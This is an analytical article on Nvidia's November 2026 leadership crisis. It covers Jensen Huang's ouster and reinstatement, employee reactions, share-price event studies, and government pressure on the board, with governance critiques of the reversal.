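Kress finished by describing a University of Florida football game where tens of thousands of fans sang together. The audience applauded, and the loudspeakers played Tom Petty's "I Won't Back Down".

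### How divided employees were

The attendee who spoke to CNBC thought the general mood favoured Huang's return, while another source said staff welcomed what the executives said. Both could be right, because someone who missed Huang could still be glad to hear about a pay rise. Several employees told CNBC that his offer to return, posted the day before the meeting, had excited them.

Some of Huang's supporters were very attached to him. Nik Spirin, an AI engineer at Nvidia, wrote on social media that Huang was the soul and the brain of the company. A person on X who claimed to work there wrote that Huang had probably saved them from a lifetime of debt, though they had only walked past him once, at headquarters. They also called ousting him "financial suicide". For employees paid in shares, loyalty to Huang was hard to separate from concern about their own savings, especially if they thought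 his departure had caused the share price to fall.

Other employees were looking forward to an Nvidia without Huang. Three current and former employees told the *New York Times* that some staff had felt alienated over the past year by his political relationship with President Trump and his position on safety evaluations of AI systems. The complaint about safety evaluations may be related to his public defence of open models.

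Three people are too few to show how common these views were, and some of them had already left. But their complaints had nothing to do with the affairs. An employee who disliked Huang's politics in the summer would probably have wanted a different chief executive even if Kim had cleared him.

WIRED put Nvidia's workforce at nearly 49,000, more than the petition campaign had assumed, so the 10,000 self-described employees who signed would be about 20% of the staff. The 1,600 comments on the internal post came from at most about 3% of employees. Huang had thousands of supporters at Nvidia, though perhaps not a majority.

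His return did not end the disagreement. Digital Journal's *Nvidia staff chant, holler and hug at Huang's triumphant return* (2026) describes a crowd of employees chanting his name and hugging him. Others reportedly called his return "the worst outcome", a phrase in the headline of Freedman's *Jensen Huang returns to applause from employees at Nvidia HQ* (2026). Employees unhappy about his return would not usually join the crowd greeting him, so the scenes at headquarters made the staff look more united than they were.

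### Resignations and poaching

Before the meeting, a senior employee who wanted Huang to return wrote to the board, warning that Nvidia would lose irreplaceable people if it did not consider bringing him back. By 20 November Nvidia had not confirmed how many engineers had left or received outside offers, according to EconoTimes, and there were no reports of a wave of resignations.

Huang was away for only 11 days, too short a time for the lack of resignations to show much. Engineers who decided on 12 November to leave would still have needed to find another job, and after the 18th they also had a reason to stay until the December awards. Some may have been waiting to see whether the board would change its mind.

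His reinstatement may have reassured the engineers who wanted him back, but it created a different problem among senior managers. In *The career dilemma facing Nvidia's executive bench after Jensen Huang's return*, Umoh (2026) argues that executives who hope to run a company now have little prospect of running Nvidia, and that recruiters could take advantage of this. She also thinks the board appeared to consider none of them ready for the top job, but the search had barely begun, so it is weak evidence for that. Her point about ambition is stronger, because Buck and his colleagues had just spent a morning showing that they could manage without Huang, and five days later they were working for him again.

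## What the share price showed

Nvidia's shares closed at about $155 on 17 November, shortly before Jones ruled out Huang's return. By Friday the 20th they had fallen to $125.53. On Monday the 23rd the board reinstated Huang, and the shares rose 31% that day. The fall was partly because investors thought Nvidia was worth far less without him, but much of it had other causes.

### Closing prices from 6 to 24 November

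The table uses closing prices from regular trading in New York. News outlets published the closes for 9, 12, 18 and 20 November, and the others are calculated from reported percentage changes. The market values assume 24.12 billion shares. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, shows how the wider market moved.

| Date | Close | Change | Market value | S&P 500 | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
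| 6 Nov | $186.64 | – | $4.50tn | – | Last close before the *Financial Times* report on Huang and Alice Huang |
| 9 Nov | $178.67 | −4.3% | $4.31tn | +2.3% | First trading since Huang's apology |
| 10 Nov | $168.90 | −5.5% | $4.07tn | −0.4% | Independent directors hire Joon H. Kim |
| 11 Nov | $173.73 | +2.9% | $4.19tn | +1.3% | Report of a second relationship, late in the day |
| 12 Nov | $166.19 | −4.3% | $4.01tn | −0.4% | Huang's departure |
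| 13 Nov | $162.84 | −2.0% | $3.93tn | −0.4% | Petition begins |
| 16 Nov | $156.14 | −4.1% | $3.77tn | −1.9% | Sources say the board is not considering his return |
| 17 Nov | $155.45 | −0.4% | $3.75tn | −1.0% | Results and refusal, both after the close |
| 18 Nov | $150.96 | −2.9% | $3.64tn | −0.2% | First trading day after the refusal |
| 19 Nov | $145.98 | −3.3% | $3.52tn | −2.0% | Fears of higher interest rates |
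| 20 Nov | $125.53 | −14.0% | $3.03tn | −3.7% | Reports of an accounting inquiry |
| 23 Nov | $165.05 | +31.5% | $3.98tn | +4.7% | Huang's reinstatement |
| 24 Nov | $155.38 | −5.9% | $3.75tn | −0.5% | Technology shares fall again |

Headlines often used prices from before the market closed. On 12 November the shares opened 13% down at $151.01 and fell to $148.80 before recovering most of the loss, according to 楚楚's (2026) market summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *英伟达跌超4%，AMD、博通上涨；美股三大指数收跌*. That morning, AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the week's loss at about $800 billion, but by the close it was just under $500 billion.

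Huamani and Madhani reported that the shares opened 33% higher on 23 November, at $165.57, but that price is 32% above Friday's close. The shares rose as much as 36.6% that day, according to CNA's *Wall Street jumps back as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

Nvidia's shares were falling well before the affair became public. They peaked at a record $239.24 on 6 October and had fallen 22% by 6 November, a loss of about $1.3 trillion in market value. Investors were worried about how much companies were borrowing to build data centres and whether AI would earn enough to repay the debt. The *New York Times* report of 29 October about Alice Huang may have contributed to the fall, but the S&P 500 had also peaked on 6 October.

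### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a piece of news from whatever else the market was doing. They first predict how much a share should have moved, given the market's movement that day, and then subtract the prediction from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

The simplest prediction is that the share moves by the same percentage as the market. A better one multiplies the market's return by the share's beta, which measures how strongly the share normally responds to the market. If a share has a beta of 2 and the market rises 1%, the predicted return is 2%. Researchers usually estimate beta from months of daily prices before the event, and add a small constant for the share's average drift.

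Nvidia's share price tends to move more than the market, so the next table shows results for betas of 1 and 2, which are round assumptions rather than estimates. The last row subtracts the return of an index of chip companies, which removes most of the effect of general AI news.

| | 12 November, departure | 18 November, day after the refusal | 23 November, reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's return | −4.34% | −2.89% | +31.48% |
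| S&P 500's return | −0.35% | −0.23% | +4.73% |
| Abnormal return, beta of 1 | −3.99% | −2.66% | +26.75% |
| Abnormal return, beta of 2 | −3.64% | −2.43% | +22.02% |
| Nvidia's return minus the chip index's | −3.80% | −2.99% | about +17% |

The choice of beta hardly affects the results for the first two days, because the market barely moved. The abnormal loss was roughly $150–170 billion on the day of the departure and $90–100 billion on the day after the refusal. The abnormal gain on the day of the reinstatement was $670–810 billion.

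The last figure is the least reliable because subtracting the market's gain also subtracts part of the effect being measured. News of Huang's return clearly moved the market. Nvidia made up about 5% of the S&P 500 that morning, so its own rise accounts for about a third of the index's gain, and other AI companies rose on the same news.

### The departure

A fall of about 4% is small for the loss of a founder who had run the company for 33 years. One reason is that an event study measures only the effect of unexpected news. When trading closed on 11 November, Huang had already admitted an affair and the board was investigating him, so investors must have thought he might leave.

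The larger losses came earlier. On 9 November, the first trading day after his apology, Nvidia fell 4.3% while the S&P 500 had its best day since April and chip companies rose by about 7%. According to 中国宁波网's *英伟达收跌4.27%创7个月新低 市值一日蒸发超1900亿美元* (2026), it was only the third time since Nvidia joined the index in 2001 that its shares had dropped more than 4% on a day when the index gained more than 2%. Over that day and the next, the abnormal loss was about 12% with a beta of 1, or 14% with a beta of 2, at least three times the loss on the day he left. The board was still publicly backing him at the time.

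Some of that loss probably reflected the chance that Nvidia would lose Huang. But investors also had reason to fear lawsuits, a criminal case over smuggled chips and stricter export rules. Before the departure on 12 November, JPMorgan's analysts said the risk of tighter limits on shipments to China had risen, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The share price can't show how much each concern contributed to the fall.

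Shares in Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom rose 5.9% and 5.5% on 12 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). If investors had mainly been giving up on AI, those shares should have fallen too. Investors seem to have expected Nvidia to lose some business to its competitors.

The recovery during the day is harder to explain. Small investors bought a net $111 million of Nvidia shares in the first half hour, more than 40 times the usual amount, according to Vanda Research figures that 楚楚 cites. That was a record, but it was tiny compared with the roughly $370 billion in value that Nvidia regained between the opening and the close. Larger investors must also have decided that the opening price was too low.

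### The refusal and the fall to $125.53

Nvidia's results and the board's refusal both came out on the evening of 17 November, so the next day's return reflects both the good results and a refusal that many shareholders considered bad news. The after-hours prices help a little to separate the two. Nvidia was still up by more than 4% about two hours after Jones had spoken, according to 凤凰网, and by nearly 4% before trading opened the next morning. These traders knew about the refusal and still paid more for the shares than before.

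The shares then fell during the regular session and closed 2.9% down. The Korean market report *뉴욕증시 혼조⋯다우 1.11%↓·나스닥 0.42%↑* (정, 2026) lists the refusal as one cause, alongside Nvidia's delay in filing its quarterly report and the *Wall Street Journal* report of a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation. The fall was specific to Nvidia, since AMD and Broadcom rose again. But Nvidia had moved by 2% or more on six of the previous seven trading days, so an abnormal loss of under 3% is weak evidence that the refusal itself did much damage.

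Nvidia lost 19% of its value, or about $720 billion, between the close on 17 November and the close on 20 November. Most of the loss came on the Friday.

Thursday's fall had little to do with Huang. Nvidia was up nearly 5% early in the day but closed down 3.3% as the whole market dropped. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) attributes the market's drop to fears that the Federal Reserve would keep raising interest rates. AMD fell more than twice as much as Nvidia.

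On Friday, reports appeared that the Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement staff were examining possible accounting problems at Nvidia. The reports did not specify the problems, and an inquiry does not show that a company did anything wrong. *英伟达暴泻14%，Anthropic跌8.5%，纳指抹去年内涨幅* (楚楚, 2026) reports that the shares had already dropped noticeably before this news and then fell further.

Other chip companies had a day almost as bad. AMD fell 13.3%, Micron 13.9% and Broadcom 12.2% (이, 2026, *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심*), and the chip index lost 10.7%. Investors sold almost anything connected with AI because they doubted that spending on data centres could continue. President Trump also said that day he would tax companies that built data centres abroad.

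Nvidia did only about three percentage points worse than the chip index, and the accounting reports alone could explain that gap. 财联社's *美股收盘：AI交易遭遇猛烈抛售，纳指重挫5%* (2026), a Chinese market report, instead attributes Nvidia's losing streak to growing worry about its future without Huang. That worry may have made investors more nervous about the whole industry, because Nvidia supplies or finances so much of it. But investors also sold AMD, which suggests they were not mainly punishing Nvidia for turning Huang down.

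### Whether Huang was worth a trillion dollars

Nvidia gained about $950 billion on 23 November, the largest one-day increase in any company's market value. It had lost less than a fifth as much when Huang left. *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) treats the gain as investors' valuation of him, but if that were right, his departure should have cost Nvidia a similar amount.

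Changing expectations can explain part of the difference. Suppose investors thought Nvidia was worth $600 billion more with Huang than without him. If they put his chance of staying at 60% on 11 November and his chance of returning at 35% a day later, the departure would have taken 25% of $600 billion, or $150 billion, off the company's value. If the refusal then cut his chance of returning to 20%, it would have taken off another $90 billion. Reinstatement would have raised the chance from 20% to 100%, adding $480 billion. These numbers are invented, and others would fit about as well, but they show that one fixed value for Huang can produce two small losses and a large gain.

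They still don't reach $950 billion. Some of the rest was probably a rebound from Friday's panic. Intel rose 16% and Micron about 19% on Monday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026), though neither had changed its chief executive. Nvidia had also said that senior government officials had given it confidence that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Investors could take that as a sign that the government was less likely to punish the company, which would make Nvidia more valuable whoever ran it.

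Comparing prices over the whole period avoids some of the noise. From the close on 11 November, just before the departure, to the close on 23 November, Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 both fell 5.0%. On this rough measure, the reinstatement offset the departure's effect on the share price and added nothing more.

Monday's gain did not erase the scandal's effect on Nvidia's shares, which were still almost 12% lower on 23 November than on 6 November, while the S&P 500 was down only about 2%. Huang was back, but the investigations were continuing. The next day Nvidia lost more than $230 billion in market value, about a quarter of Monday's gain. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) quotes an Allianz strategist, Maximilian Bong-Maurer, who blamed worries about data-centre spending and inflation.

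### Analysts and large investors

Several analysts became much less optimistic as soon as Huang left. John Vinh of KeyBanc stopped recommending the shares and said Nvidia would struggle to find a successor with comparable leadership and vision. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research cut his target price from $315 to $185, and Mark Lipacis of Evercore ISI cut his from $465 to $186. The shares fell only 4% that day, and the new targets were still about 12% above the closing price, so Reitzes and Lipacis had probably stopped predicting a large rise rather than decided that losing Huang made Nvidia worth as much as 60% less.

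Others thought Huang mattered less than demand for chips. Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital Management said on 12 November that customers would switch if AMD's or Google's chips became better than Nvidia's. That is a reason to keep investing in AI, but it offers little reassurance to Nvidia's shareholders.

After Huang returned, Thomas Martin of Globalt Investments said the day's trading bore out the idea that Huang was "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Sam North, an analyst at eToro, told Gulf News that the rally showed how much still rested "on one man", and that the board's reversal raised questions about governance and succession. North's worry is a good one, because even with Huang reinstated, Nvidia's value can still swing by hundreds of billions of dollars depending on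 whether he works there.

It is unclear how hard investors pressed the directors. Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker wrote to the board openly and also joined the private lobbying. The largest fund managers seem to have kept their views to themselves. Hong reports that Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, said many people had wanted Huang back but that it would be "impossible to know" how far shareholders had intervened.

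Nvidia's directors turned Huang down on a Tuesday, and by Friday the company was worth $720 billion less. Most of that fall would probably have happened even if they had reinstated him, but a director looking at the share price that weekend could not have been sure of that. Shareholders who blamed the board would not have waited for a study of how much of the fall the decision had caused.

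## Government pressure and the reversal of 23 November

Nvidia's directors reinstated Huang six days after refusing to. President Trump said they had done what he wanted, although a week earlier his Treasury secretary had been telling them to hire an outsider.

### Bessent's advice and Trump's

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed Nvidia on Fox News on Sunday 15 November. He wanted a "dramatic shakeup" at the company (Hindustan Times, *Treasury secretary Scott Bessent calls for 'dramatic shakeup' at Nvidia*, 2026). *Bessent questions did Nvidia "goose" earnings with suspect China chip sales* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the directors needed "to go outside the company" for their next leader. That counted against Kress and Nvidia's other senior managers as well as Huang.

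Bessent accused Nvidia of a "culture of noncompliance" and said it was "obvious" that some companies it did business with were shells for Chinese interests. He also asked whether Nvidia had pushed "seemingly illicit sales" to inflate its revenue and earnings. Nvidia did not immediately respond.

Megaspeed's purchases alone were too small to have inflated Nvidia's revenue by much. But Bessent had several customers in mind, and it is not clear how much the others bought.

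He wanted answers from the board and its outside lawyers within ten days, by 25 November. The directors reinstated Huang on 23 November, while the lawyers were still investigating.

Bessent was arguing with his own colleagues as well as with Nvidia. In the preceding days he had said the Commerce Department needed to explain why it had not controlled Nvidia's exports more tightly, and other officials accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling new limits. On the day of the Fox interview, the Commerce Department released its new export rule, which the Treasury had helped write.

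Trump was much friendlier to Huang the next morning. He told reporters "I would not mind that" about a reinstatement, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Open to Reinstatement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He doubted that Alice Huang was a spy, and said people usually make that claim about any beautiful woman who comes from China. Reuters' *Trump backs potential return of Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that he also said he would look into the matter and might raise it with President Xi Jinping on his trip to Asia. He had no plans to replace Lutnick.

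By the time the directors refused Huang on 17 November, the administration had given them two different messages. Bessent wanted an outsider, while Trump would not mind having Huang back. They could turn Huang down without openly defying Trump, because Trump had not yet asked them for anything.

### Who spoke to whom

On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, which he thought would be best for both the company and the country (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia announced the reinstatement within hours.

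Trump's public post probably came too late to have started the reversal. EconoTimes dates the board's action to that same Sunday, and board meetings require 24 hours' notice, so unless the directors waived it, someone had called the meeting by Saturday. Nvidia also says the board held a series of discussions and meetings with Huang before it voted. What the directors heard in private therefore matters more than the post.

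Several contacts are on record, mostly because Trump talked about them afterwards:

- Trump spoke to Huang on Sunday. Huang assured him that he would work harder than before, Huamani and Madhani report.
- Vice President JD Vance also spoke to Huang, at Trump's request, according to the *Financial Times*.
- Trump told CNBC that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly".
- Nvidia says that the board received input from "senior levels" of the US government.

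It is unclear how much direct contact Trump had with the directors. In the same CNBC interview, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), he said he did not know the board members, except perhaps one. He also declined to tell reporters whether he had called into the board meeting. "Basically, I was represented at the board," he said, without naming his representative. He may have spoken to one or two directors and left the rest to his staff and Huang's friends.

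The best-supported part of Trump's account concerns national security. He said the directors had asked for assurance that Huang was not a threat and that his administration had given it, "at least with everything we know". Nvidia also said in its announcement that the board relied on what the government told it. If the directors did ask, they were presumably already considering Huang's return, since they would have had little need for the assurance otherwise.

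There may be few written records of the conversations between Trump and Huang. Huang later told Congress that he generally went somewhere private to take the president's calls, and that they rarely texted and never emailed, according to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026). He did not recall whether he had deleted any messages from Trump. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had now promised to keep his messages with the president and senior officials.

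There is no public evidence that anyone in the government threatened Nvidia. After the vote, Trump said it would have been "a disaster, in my opinion" if the board had fought him, though he could have meant a disaster for the share price. But the directors knew that Nvidia depends on his administration for export licences, so they could see the risk of refusing him even without a threat.

### What "no evidence" meant

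On Monday Trump wrote that, according to Attorney General Todd Blanche, the government "does not possess evidence" of unlawful conduct by Huang. He went further on CNBC, saying that "a very thorough investigation" had taken place and that the Justice Department felt Huang was "exonerated". He added, "I don't know what word you want to use."

Exonerating someone means concluding that he did not do what people accused him of, whereas saying that you have no evidence only describes what is in your files, which depends on how hard you have looked. For example, police who have never searched a house can truthfully say they have no evidence of stolen goods inside.

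Blanche's reported statement was also narrow. It covered only unlawful conduct by Huang, not by Alice Huang, Megaspeed or the rest of Nvidia. A chief executive can mislead his directors about an affair or have a relationship with a subordinate without committing a crime, so even if the statement was completely accurate, it left most of the board's questions about Huang unanswered.

The investigation was probably not very thorough. Trump was still saying on 16 November that he would look into whether Alice Huang was a spy, so he had a week at most to get an answer. People familiar with the matter later told Reuters that the Justice Department had never opened a formal investigation of Alice Huang. In *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026), Meeks said Jensen Huang had confirmed under oath that nobody from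 the administration had contacted him or Nvidia's staff.

Meeks must mean that nobody contacted them as part of the investigation Trump described, because the president and vice president had both spoken to Huang that weekend. Officials could still have learned a lot from intelligence reports and the Megaspeed case without interviewing him. But if they wanted to know whether he had told Alice Huang anything sensitive, he was an obvious person to ask.

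Over the next two weeks the government extended its assurances from Huang to Nvidia, while a criminal investigation of one of the company's former customers was still open. On 24 November Blanche spoke of a "collective consensus" among federal agencies that the alleged affair had created no national security risk. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* on 30 November that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Mollman reports. Blanche said much the same on 6 December.

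Some intelligence officials may not have shared this consensus. According to Sargent (2026) in *Transcript*, a podcast episode from the liberal magazine *The New Republic*, leaks to the press suggested that they remained deeply concerned about the threat Huang might pose. The leakers are anonymous and may have wanted to embarrass Trump, who, if their concerns were real, had just overruled them in public. Blanche gave his account under his own name, but he works for Trump and had not published any evidence. Neither the leaks nor Blanche's account is a very good basis for judging how the agencies as a whole saw the risk.

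When CNBC's Eamon Javers asked Trump about the report that Alice Huang had been in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, Trump replied, "Well, who isn't in contact?" He said that China speaks to everybody, including him, and that losing Jensen Huang's "brain power" would be "a far bigger threat". This is a respectable argument for accepting a risk because Huang is so valuable, but it does not support the board's stronger claim that his return "poses no national security risk".

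The directors had to rely on the government for some of this information. They could not read classified reports, and Joon H. Kim, the lawyer investigating for them, could do so only if officials gave him access. But the administration was also lobbying for Huang's return. A board would normally be careful about a reference from someone who badly wanted the candidate hired, and there is no sign that the directors got a second opinion from officials with no stake in the outcome.

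### The reasons Nvidia gave

The directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, just as they had unanimously accepted his resignation. Nvidia gave four reasons in its announcement:

| Reason given on 23 November | New since 17 November? |
|---|---|
| After talking to Huang, the board was satisfied with his candour | Yes, because Nvidia had not mentioned such talks before |
| The board was also satisfied with his ability to lead | Mostly not, because he had already led Nvidia for 33 years |
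| Because of the government's input, the board was confident that his return posed no security risk | Yes, as far as the public knows |
| His return was in the best interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers | Partly, because the shares had since fallen 19% |

The reference to candour suggests that the board had doubted Huang's honesty, since a company does not usually announce that it is satisfied with its chief executive's honesty otherwise. The order of events had already made it seem likely that Huang's reported denials about Alice Huang contributed to his departure, but the board had not raised the subject in public until it declared the problem solved.

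Nvidia did not explain how the talks had solved the problem. The directors may have learned something useful in five days if they compared Huang's answers with his travel records and Kim's findings so far. But if they only listened to him and found him sincere, they knew little more than they had on 8 November, when they expressed confidence in him four days before parting with him.

The announcement also left out the only explanation that Harvey Jones, the chairman, had given for the departure. On 17 November he said that Huang had resigned after behaviour inconsistent with Nvidia's code of conduct. Six days later the board gave its views on candour and national security instead. Nothing that happened in the meantime could have made the behaviour more acceptable, so the directors must have decided that it was not serious enough to keep him out, or that it was serious but Nvidia needed him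 anyway.

The second explanation seems more likely. Jones had already made the behaviour sound serious to investors, and the board's final reason concerned what was best for the people who depend on Nvidia.

The ten directors may not have been equally keen, even though the vote was unanimous. Once six of them had decided to bring Huang back, the other four could have gone along or voted against a man they would have to work with the next morning. Boards often argue in private and then vote together, because a split vote invites journalists and plaintiffs to ask what the minority was worried about.

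### Whether the board did what Trump wanted

On Monday, Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He called his intervention "very important" and claimed to have "convinced" the directors, a claim CBS News quoted in its headline, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board and "convinced them"*. The White House communications director, Steven Cheung, told *Newsweek* that the president was "totally involved".

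Trump's claim deserves more weight than most political boasts because Nvidia partly confirmed it. The company did not have to mention the government, and by doing so it acknowledged that officials had taken part in a decision that companies normally make alone. Trump did have a motive to claim credit, since the decision was very popular with investors and the S&P 500 rose by almost 5% that day.

The directors had other reasons to change their minds. A private group of investors and executives had been lobbying for Huang since the day he left, thousands of people who said they worked at Nvidia had signed the petition, and the share price had fallen sharply. Trump said that the fall in technology shares had "probably" influenced him too, but that he cared more about the long term and the chips that Huang had "in his brain". The share price may therefore have influenced the directors both directly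 and through Trump.

The government's assurance was probably necessary for the reversal. Without it, the directors would have been rehiring Huang before they had finished investigating the report that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, and they could not have told shareholders that he was safe. But the assurance only removed an objection to rehiring him. Trump's wishes, the falling share price and the supporters' campaign gave the directors reasons to want him back, and the public evidence does not show which of these mattered most.

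Trump said afterwards that the directors had been "placed in a very bad position" and had acted responsibly. He would not say who should sit on the board. He also said that the directors had forced Huang out, which contradicts Jones's statement that the resignation was voluntary.

### The staff meeting of 24 November

Huang spoke to employees at an all-hands meeting the day after his return. The journalist Marisa Kabas listened to the audio and published his remarks in *TRANSCRIPT* (Kabas, 2026). Huang asked for applause for Kress and then for Nvidia's "amazing executive team", and told staff he was "deeply sorry" for disappointing them.

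His apology of 8 November had not mentioned Nvidia's rules. This time he said he had violated the code of conduct, parts of which he had written himself. "It is the reason why I submitted my resignation," he said, adding that he would have asked the same of any employee. His statement adds support to Jones's explanation, although Huang had an obvious interest in agreeing with the chairman who had just rehired him.

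He then raised the question of why he was back. He told employees that when someone breaks the code, "the facts and circumstances are always going to be evaluated", and that this applied to all of them. He said the directors had thought deeply about his case and judged it in context.

Companies do handle misconduct this way, and a rule that ignored circumstances would often be unfair. But it matters which circumstances count. Some concern the misconduct, such as whether anybody was harmed or the person owned up promptly, and others concern how much the company needs the person. In its public reasons, the board said far more about Huang's value than about what he had done, so an engineer who broke the same rule would have little reason to expect the same result.

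Huang also denied that the government had given him special treatment. He mentioned rumours that "apparently I'm a tech bro, and therefore I'm back", and called this "completely untrue" (Ferreira, 2026, *Jensen Huang denies special government treatment at first Nvidia all-hands since return*).

Huang may have meant that officials had not excused him from any investigation. He faced hours of hostile questions in Congress the following week, and Commerce moved to blacklist Megaspeed on the day he returned. In the ordinary sense, though, his denial is hard to accept. Few executives who lose their jobs can expect calls from the president and vice president, a public statement that the attorney general has no evidence against them, and official reassurance for their former employer, all within about two days. Huang could have argued, as Trump did, that he deserved this help because of Nvidia's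 importance, but that would have been a defence of special treatment.

### The president's links to Nvidia

The *New York Times* found a dozen ties between Trump's family and Nvidia, according to Stanciuc, and members of Congress were considering them by the time Huang testified on 1 December. The number alone means little, because Nvidia sells to or invests in so much of the AI industry that any family with many technology interests would probably have some connection to it. Millions of Americans also own a little of Nvidia through index funds.

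The Trump family's investments would matter if a family member stood to gain a lot from Huang's return in particular. Nvidia shares rose 31% on 23 November, so anyone with a large holding gained that day. A large holding in the family would have given Trump a conflict of interest, but it would not show that he acted because of it. He had long praised Huang publicly, and he could have wanted to stop a market crash whatever his relatives owned.

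Nvidia had also given $25 million towards the new White House ballroom, a favourite project of Trump's. Huang confirmed the amount at the Senate hearing on 3 December. He had told House investigators two days earlier that the White House had asked Nvidia for support. He did not know who made the request but said it was not Trump and, to his knowledge, not Lutnick either.

Meeks pointed out that Nvidia had made the donation shortly before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. The gift was less than half an hour's revenue for Nvidia at its autumn 2026 rate, and a licence policy worth billions would be an extraordinary return on it. But Nvidia had been lobbying openly for such sales, and the timing alone does not show that the money made any difference. The request is troubling even if the money had no effect, because a company that needs government licences will find it hard to refuse.

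Huang told investigators that his relationship with the president was respectful. "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," he said, and he offered to be just as available to members of Congress. He named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration, and said he had spoken to Trump only a handful of times in the year before October 2026. That seems few for a well-known friendship, although the two also met in person.

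According to Meeks, the White House gave Huang guidance before he testified, including a reminder to be "thoughtful". Meeks called this a thinly veiled attempt to limit Huang's testimony. A witness's own lawyer would give much the same advice, but it is less innocent coming from the White House because the committees were also looking into its conduct.

### What came with the return

Nvidia announced no penalty for Huang and no limit on his authority. He regained all three of his posts, as president, chief executive and director. He agreed to cooperate with the board's investigation, as he had already promised to do on 8 November.

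The announcement did not say whether someone else would now decide the pay and promotion of the employees with whom Huang had reportedly had relationships. That condition would have been easy to set and would have dealt directly with the conflict of interest over which he seems to have lost his job. The board may have arranged it privately. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, listed the controls on Huang among the questions his return had left open.

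The changes were to the structure around him:

- Jones remained chairman. Nvidia had no chair in Huang's earlier time as chief executive, so an independent director now leads the board that supervises him.
- The committee on national security and export controls, which the board had announced on 17 November, stayed in place.
- Nvidia began looking for a chief compliance officer, a new position, who would report to the board's nominating and governance committee.
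- Kress went back to being finance chief only.

Only the compliance position was new on 23 November. It is a sensible addition, because a compliance officer who answers to directors can report on the chief executive without asking his permission. But the position offers no protection until someone starts, and a search takes months.

The board also said that its investigation would "proceed to conclusion". In his post on Monday, Trump called on Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of "compliance with U.S. export controls", but the inquiry the directors had announced was about a foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang. Kim could cover both, but people outside the company will not easily be able to tell whether he does.

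Nvidia did not mention a succession plan or say what would happen to the search for a chief executive that Jones had described to investors six days earlier. The 11 days without Huang had shown how much the company needed such a plan. He was 63, and the board could have kept the search firm to help prepare several internal candidates without suggesting that he was about to leave.

### Criticism and defence of the reversal

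Corporate governance experts told CBS News that the reversal undermined the board's credibility and raised doubts about whether Nvidia would enforce its own rules. One said it showed a "lack of courage". The loss of credibility is a practical problem as well as an embarrassment, because Jones's last statement to investors about the board's intentions held for less than a week, and they will remember that when he makes another.

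It is less certain that the directors lacked courage. They had forced out one of the world's most admired executives and then publicly refused to reinstate him despite the petition, and a timid board would probably have done neither. By 22 November, however, giving in had become the easiest course, because it would please the president, much of the staff and most of the people selling Nvidia's shares.

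Many of the board's defenders mostly argued that it had no choice, rather than praising its judgment. Dan Ives, a technology analyst at Yorkville Ives & Co., told *Fortune* that the directors "knew" they had to bring Huang back, and that the US technology sector needed it. Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written the previous Friday that everyone in technology thought the board had made a huge mistake, except the board, whose members "are not in tech". That was unfair to Jones, who used to run Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. And Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of Nvidia, had just told its employees how much Huang's conduct disturbed him.

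A better defence is that the directors reversed their decision because the facts had changed, as boards are supposed to do. They had refused Huang on 17 November without knowing how the government saw the security risk, and Bessent's remarks gave them reason to fear that it considered the risk serious. Then officials with access to the intelligence told them that there was no problem, and Huang answered their questions. The shares fell so far that shareholders could fairly ask what the board was protecting them from. On this view, it would have been stubborn to stick to a decision simply because Jones had announced it.

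This defence justifies reopening the question fairly well, but it does not explain why the directors had to settle it that weekend. Kim was less than two weeks into his investigation. They could have announced that the government's assurance had removed one obstacle and that they would decide on Huang when Kim reported. Investors would have known that Huang was likely to return, which might have calmed the market almost as well as reinstating him. His friends Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker had originally asked for little more than that. Instead, the directors gave up their best chance to attach conditions, and Kim has to finish investigating a man who is running the company again.

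The directors might reply that Nvidia could not have withstood several more months of uncertainty. Friday's 14% fall in the share price would have frightened any board, even though most chip companies fell almost as far. If the directors expected another such week, they had a serious reason to act at once. They did not give that reason in the announcement, perhaps because admitting it would have encouraged future campaigners to wait for the shares to fall.

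Members of Congress were more interested in the president's role. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said the administration's rush to reinstate Huang "underscores the need for Congress to act", and promised to investigate any wrongdoing by officials, Huang or other Nvidia executives. Meeks wanted to know why Trump had said that an investigation had cleared Huang. Some Republicans also objected, including Michael McCaul, who called the push for reinstatement a national security risk. Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the two House chairmen who questioned Huang, did not ask for his removal. They said nobody could question his brilliance but that they would continue to hold him accountable, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and they wanted Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

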